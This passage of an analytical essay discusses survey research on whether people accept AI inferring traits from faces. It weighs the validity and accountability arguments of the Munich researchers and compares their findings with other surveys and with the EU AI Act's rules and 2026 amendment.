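Part of the gap between Kenya and Japan comes from undecided people, who were much more common in Japan. Without the neutral reasons, the favourable share is still about 55 percent in Kenya and 35 percent in Japan, and classification errors probably can't explain a gap that large. Age or survey habits could explain it rather than national culture. Just over half of the Kenyan participants were under 35, compared with about a fifth of the Japanese, and people in some countries are more inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Ullstein and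 colleagues deliberately avoid cultural explanations.

In all four countries, participants called an inference irrelevant significantly more often for hiring than for advertising. Kenya was the only country where participants called inferences relevant more often than irrelevant even for hiring.

### Is there a common sense about faces?

Ullstein and colleagues conclude from both studies that there is no "common sense" facial inference. They are responding to developers who treat categories such as gender and race as obvious, or who argue that software may read faces because people do it all the time. The disagreement over skin color and beauty is good evidence against such claims. People who agree that an attribute is visible may still disagree about how to define it, as the objections to binary gender labels show.

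Still, people in all these groups largely agreed that software should not infer intelligence or trustworthiness, and that agreement might itself count as common sense. This is compatible with the 2024 conclusion, which is only that common sense doesn't *support* facial classification. The argument in the 2022 paper is less careful because it relies on the fact that some participants in every group raised concerns. If a few dissenters are enough to show that a view isn't common sense, then the view that software should not infer character traits isn't common sense either.

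It seems fairer to ask whether most people agree across very different groups. By that standard, the view that AI should not infer intelligence from faces comes close to being common sense. But so might the view that AI may infer whether someone wears glasses for advertising, which would count against the researchers' claim that no facial classification qualifies. A more defensible conclusion is that common sense supports some facial inferences for some purposes. Even so, developers who appeal to common sense to justify inferring gender should also accept that it counts against inferring intelligence.

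### What other surveys have found

Independent surveys also find that people's views depend on the use, but some suggest that the public is more worried about emotion inference than the Munich ratings imply. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) found that seven in ten Americans opposed employers using AI to analyse workers' facial expressions, while 9 percent were in favour. A majority also expected the technology to misinterpret expressions. In the 2022 Munich study, by contrast, people were divided about inferring emotion expression in hiring.

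The questions were different, which may explain much of the gap. Pew asked about monitoring people at work, perhaps every day, while the Munich researchers asked about a single application photo. People may also have taken "emotion expression" to mean little more than whether someone is smiling. Either way, the Munich ratings don't show that the public consents to emotion tracking at work.

British research casts some doubt on treating advertising as the low-stakes case. *On manipulation by emotional AI* describes focus groups in which people worried that emotion profiling on social media would covertly exploit their weaknesses. The Munich scenario didn't mention this risk. The ratings might have been quite different if it had described software that times ads for moments when someone is sad and likely to spend money.

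An Australian survey of 2,006 adults found that support for facial recognition also depended on context. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that about 80 percent would let emergency workers use it to identify the dead after disasters or in war, but nearly all opposed its use in workplaces and public spaces.

Unlike the Munich studies, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked people about inferences concerning themselves, which language models had drawn from their conversations. Participants found most of these inferences accurate but still considered some an overstep. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had a mean comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 4.82 for those that were neither. The study did not involve faces, but it suggests that people can object to an inference even when they believe it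 is correct.

Attitudes to AI have become more negative, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The Munich researchers collected their last data in March 2023, before chatbots that can read images were in wide use. People who have since watched a chatbot describe their holiday photos may be more willing to believe that AI can recognise an expression or guess an age. If they objected to AI judging intelligence because a photograph doesn't show it, they have less reason to change their minds.

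## What follows for accountability and regulation?

Engelmann and colleagues treat the choice of target variables as a problem of accountability, because the people who make it rarely have to defend it. Their argument runs like this:

1. Whoever commissions a dataset decides which attributes annotators should look for in a face, and how to define them.
2. The annotators have little power to object, because their employer depends on the client.
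3. Researchers have proposed standard ways to document a dataset, but using them is voluntary.
4. So nobody has to justify the choice, which leaves an "accountability vacuum".
5. Where unequal power creates such a vacuum, the people whom the software classifies should at least have a voice in what it may conclude about them.

Proposals for documentation include datasheets, which describe why its makers created a dataset, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what uses they intended. Making datasheets compulsory would help but wouldn't be enough, because a datasheet could accurately record that annotators rated each face for trustworthiness without giving any reason to think that faces show trustworthiness.

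The last step, consulting the public, is the most open to dispute. If nobody has to justify a label, that is a reason to require a justification, but a regulator or a panel of scientists could judge it instead of the public. Engelmann and colleagues appeal to "democratic principle" without developing the point. The case for consulting the people in the pictures is probably strongest where they can't avoid being classified, as when an employer requires a photograph. A survey also gives people little influence, since no company has to act on the results.

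### What would count as a justification?

In their 2022 study of people trained in AI, Ullstein and colleagues propose that an inference from a face should, at a minimum, be reasonably valid and rest on evidence that scientists agree is good. They leave open how much agreement is enough.

Requiring agreement makes sense because a developer can nearly always find a favourable study. Engelmann argues in his dissertation that work on facial analysis relies on the small share of papers that find first impressions accurate. He adds that many papers report links between faces and traits without correcting for the number of links tested. Suppose a team tests 20 traits unrelated to the face and accepts any result that would arise by chance no more than 5 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The usual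 remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25 percent.

Ullstein and colleagues consider usefulness and harm as well as validity. They conclude that "more often than not" there are better reasons not to build software that analyses faces to inform decisions, because they consider such inferences invalid, of little practical use, and likely to perpetuate stereotypes. That seems right about trustworthiness and intelligence. It is less convincing about glasses, which software can detect and which an optician's advertiser might reasonably want to know about. "More often than not" leaves room for such exceptions, but the researchers don't specify which ones they would allow.

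### Would better software answer the objections?

A developer might reply that accuracy will improve. If it does, the objection that AI can't tell whether someone is trustworthy will no longer hold, but people could still object that skin color shouldn't matter for a job. Opposition to character inferences is therefore more fragile than it looks from the ratings. Most of those who rejected these inferences in 2022 said that AI can't judge character, and few mentioned harm. Irrelevance wouldn't be grounds for objecting either, since employers have obvious reasons to want intelligent and trustworthy staff.

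However, some of the people who wrote that AI cannot tell meant that a portrait doesn't contain the information, so better software wouldn't help. The software would also have to be very accurate before an employer could safely rely on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy, and the software classifies 80 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 80 untrustworthy applicants and 180 trustworthy ones, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

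People also don't always want software to be accurate about them. In a 2022 study included in Engelmann's dissertation, he, Grossklags and two colleagues surveyed social media users about the profiles that platforms build from their clicks, posts and relationships. Participants believed that platforms could infer their interests and values accurately, but they cared more about limiting data collection than about having an accurate profile. They strongly wanted to see their profiles and said they would correct mistakes. They also said that seeing a profile wouldn't change how they thought of themselves, which Engelmann finds hard to believe. The study suggests that some objections would remain however much the software improved, though it wasn't about faces.

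### Can AI infer everything from everything?

It is also unclear what a higher accuracy score would prove. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) discuss this in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, as part of a broader argument about privacy law. The chapter is not the Munich group's work, since Engelmann had by then moved from Munich to Cornell Tech in New York, where Helen Nissenbaum is a professor.

Many privacy laws give extra protection to certain categories of data, such as health records or religious beliefs. This protection would achieve little if a company could use AI to infer the same sensitive information from ordinary data, such as someone's sexual orientation from their electricity use or mouse clicks. The extreme version of this claim is that AI can infer "everything from everything". Some scholars conclude that the law should stop relying on categories of data, a position that Engelmann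 and Nissenbaum call privacy nihilism.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply that many of the most striking claims rest on "conceptual overfitting". In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Conceptual overfitting means fitting a complex idea, such as depression, to data that capture little or nothing of it, because those data are easy to get. They compare this to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

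One of their examples is a study that paid crowd workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their answers, and then looked for differences in the colours of their social media photos. The study treated the questionnaire result as the correct answer for its model to match, whereas a clinician would treat it as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews and medical history.

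Other projects chain inferences, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call "proxy hopping". One project used a phone's motion sensor to infer how someone was moving, then used that movement to infer an emotion. Errors can accumulate. If each step were right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, both would be right only 64 percent of the time.

Facial analysis has the same weakness when its labels record only annotators' impressions. Better accuracy therefore answers the objection about weak evidence only if that accuracy is measured against something sound, such as how people behaved when someone trusted them with money.

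Engelmann and Nissenbaum don't doubt all AI inference. They contrast these projects with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Its developers trained it on a database that more than 50,000 biologists had built since 1971, with a mature theory of what the data represented.

Their criticism of accuracy scores goes too far in calling the choice of cut-off essentially arbitrary for models of this kind. They ask whether 72 percent accuracy at guessing political orientation from a face is high enough, and admit that they can't say. But even a well-founded medical test needs a cut-off, and people can choose one sensibly by weighing missed cases against false alarms.

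A badly founded inference can still invade someone's privacy. If an employer's software guesses that an applicant is gay, and such guesses are right 70 percent of the time, the applicant has good reason to object, whether or not the model captures anything important about sexual orientation. Existing privacy rules may therefore be inadequate even if AI can't infer everything.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum agree that rules based on data categories alone are not enough. They favour contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the setting. Judging a flow requires specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what conditions it passes. For example, an applicant who sends an employer a photograph so that the interviewer can recognise her hasn't agreed to let a software company estimate her intelligence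 from it. A law could forbid that estimate without treating every photograph as sensitive.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 argument that the decision context shouldn't affect whether an inference is acceptable. The two views are compatible only if validity and appropriateness are treated as separate tests. Context doesn't change how strong the evidence for an inference is, but it can make a well-supported inference improper. That would also explain why someone might reasonably let an advertiser, but not an employer, infer skin color.

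### What does the EU AI Act restrict?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines rules about categories with rules about settings. In their four-country study, Ullstein and colleagues describe the parts that apply to faces. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. It bans, in any setting, using biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. This second ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so it largely does not cover the stage at which annotators assign meanings to faces.

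The Act classes other systems as high-risk, including recruitment software and emotion recognition where Article 5 doesn't ban it. Companies may sell these systems if they meet duties on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The table compares these rules with the views of the 2022 participants.

| Inference | Participants' view | The Act in hiring | The Act in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
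| Emotion expression | Accepted in advertising, divided in hiring | Banned if the software infers an emotion | Allowed, but high-risk if the software infers an emotion |
| Skin color | Accepted in advertising, divided in hiring | Banned if the software uses it to infer race | Banned if the software uses it to infer race |
| Gender | Accepted in advertising, divided in hiring | Allowed, but high-risk | No specific ban |
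| Wearing glasses | Accepted in both | Allowed, but high-risk | No specific ban |
| Intelligent, trustworthy, assertive, likable | Rejected in both | Allowed, but high-risk | No specific ban |

Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, may forbid a use that the AI Act allows.

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion inference, which participants mostly tolerated, more strictly than inference of the character traits they rejected. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the workplace ban on emotion inference to job applicants. An employer may not use AI to judge from an applicant's face whether she is sad, but it may use AI to judge whether she is trustworthy, provided the system meets the high-risk duties once they apply. A company might try to avoid the ban by presenting an emotion as a lasting trait, for instance by selling a "positivity"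 score instead of a happiness score.

Article 5's ban on social scoring does cover some scores based on personality characteristics, if they lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. But the ban concerns evaluations over a period of time, so it probably doesn't cover software that judges a single application photo. For advertising, the Act mainly requires openness. A company that sorts people by biometric data generally has to tell them.

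The mismatch over emotion may be smaller than it looks. Under the Act, detecting a smile or a frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer an emotion, and some participants may have had only a smile in mind. The Pew Research Center also found opposition to employers analysing workers' expressions, a view much closer to the European rule.

Ullstein and colleagues think the ban on emotion inference is too narrow. EU legislators acknowledged "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, yet banned them only at work and in education. Since the evidence is no better elsewhere, the researchers see this limit as a sign of the power of interest groups. Lobbying may well have played a part, but the same passage of the Act also mentions the imbalance of power in those two settings. Employees and pupils can't easily refuse, which is a reason for stricter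 rules there.

### What has changed since 2024?

The duties for high-risk hiring software do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These systems include AI used in employment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the postponement as the amendment's most consequential change.

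The bans on emotion inference and biometric categorisation have applied since February 2025, and the amendment leaves them in place. It adds bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and don't concern facial analysis.

The delay is unfortunate for anyone persuaded by the accountability argument, because Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine how they label their data and what they assume the data measure. A company selling software that judges applicants' trustworthiness would have to state why it thinks its labels measure trustworthiness, which is close to what the Munich researchers want. But the company would owe this documentation mainly to regulators and customers, and the applicants might never see it.

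### What can public opinion justify?

Ullstein and colleagues write that their findings on trustworthiness and intelligence support politicians who want to ban or restrict such classifications. However, the researchers asked people to judge inferences, not laws, and people can think a practice unreasonable without wanting to make it illegal. None of the four countries is in the EU, and the group's European participants were mostly students, so the studies are weak evidence of what the wider European public would want from European law. The researchers also didn't ask about most of the traits on the Act's list, such as religion and sexual orientation.

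Critics could also object that no survey can settle what is right. Majorities can be prejudiced or misinformed, and their views differ from place to place. Kenyan participants were more favorable than Japanese ones, but it would be odd to conclude that inferences from faces are acceptable in Kenya and not in Japan. Approval is an especially poor guide when the people who approve aren't the ones harmed. If most people don't mind advertisers inferring skin color, that isn't consent from those who might lose out because of it.

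The researchers can accept all this, since they offer public opinion as a complement to ethical argument. Surveys can still show that a company is wrong to claim that nobody minds. They can also reveal considerations that developers have overlooked, such as the participants' warning that lighting distorts skin color. Where several policies are defensible, a democratic government has some reason to choose the one its citizens prefer.

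The weight those preferences deserve depends partly on what people know. Many ratings in the four-country study were at or near neutral, and Ullstein and colleagues suspect that people hear more about the benefits companies advertise than about scientists' doubts. They suggest repeating the survey after giving participants more information, including critical accounts.

Legislators could justify banning employers from inferring trustworthiness from faces without relying on a survey. The evidence for the inference is weak, and an applicant who loses a job because of it may never find out why. Public opposition would mainly make such a ban easier to pass.
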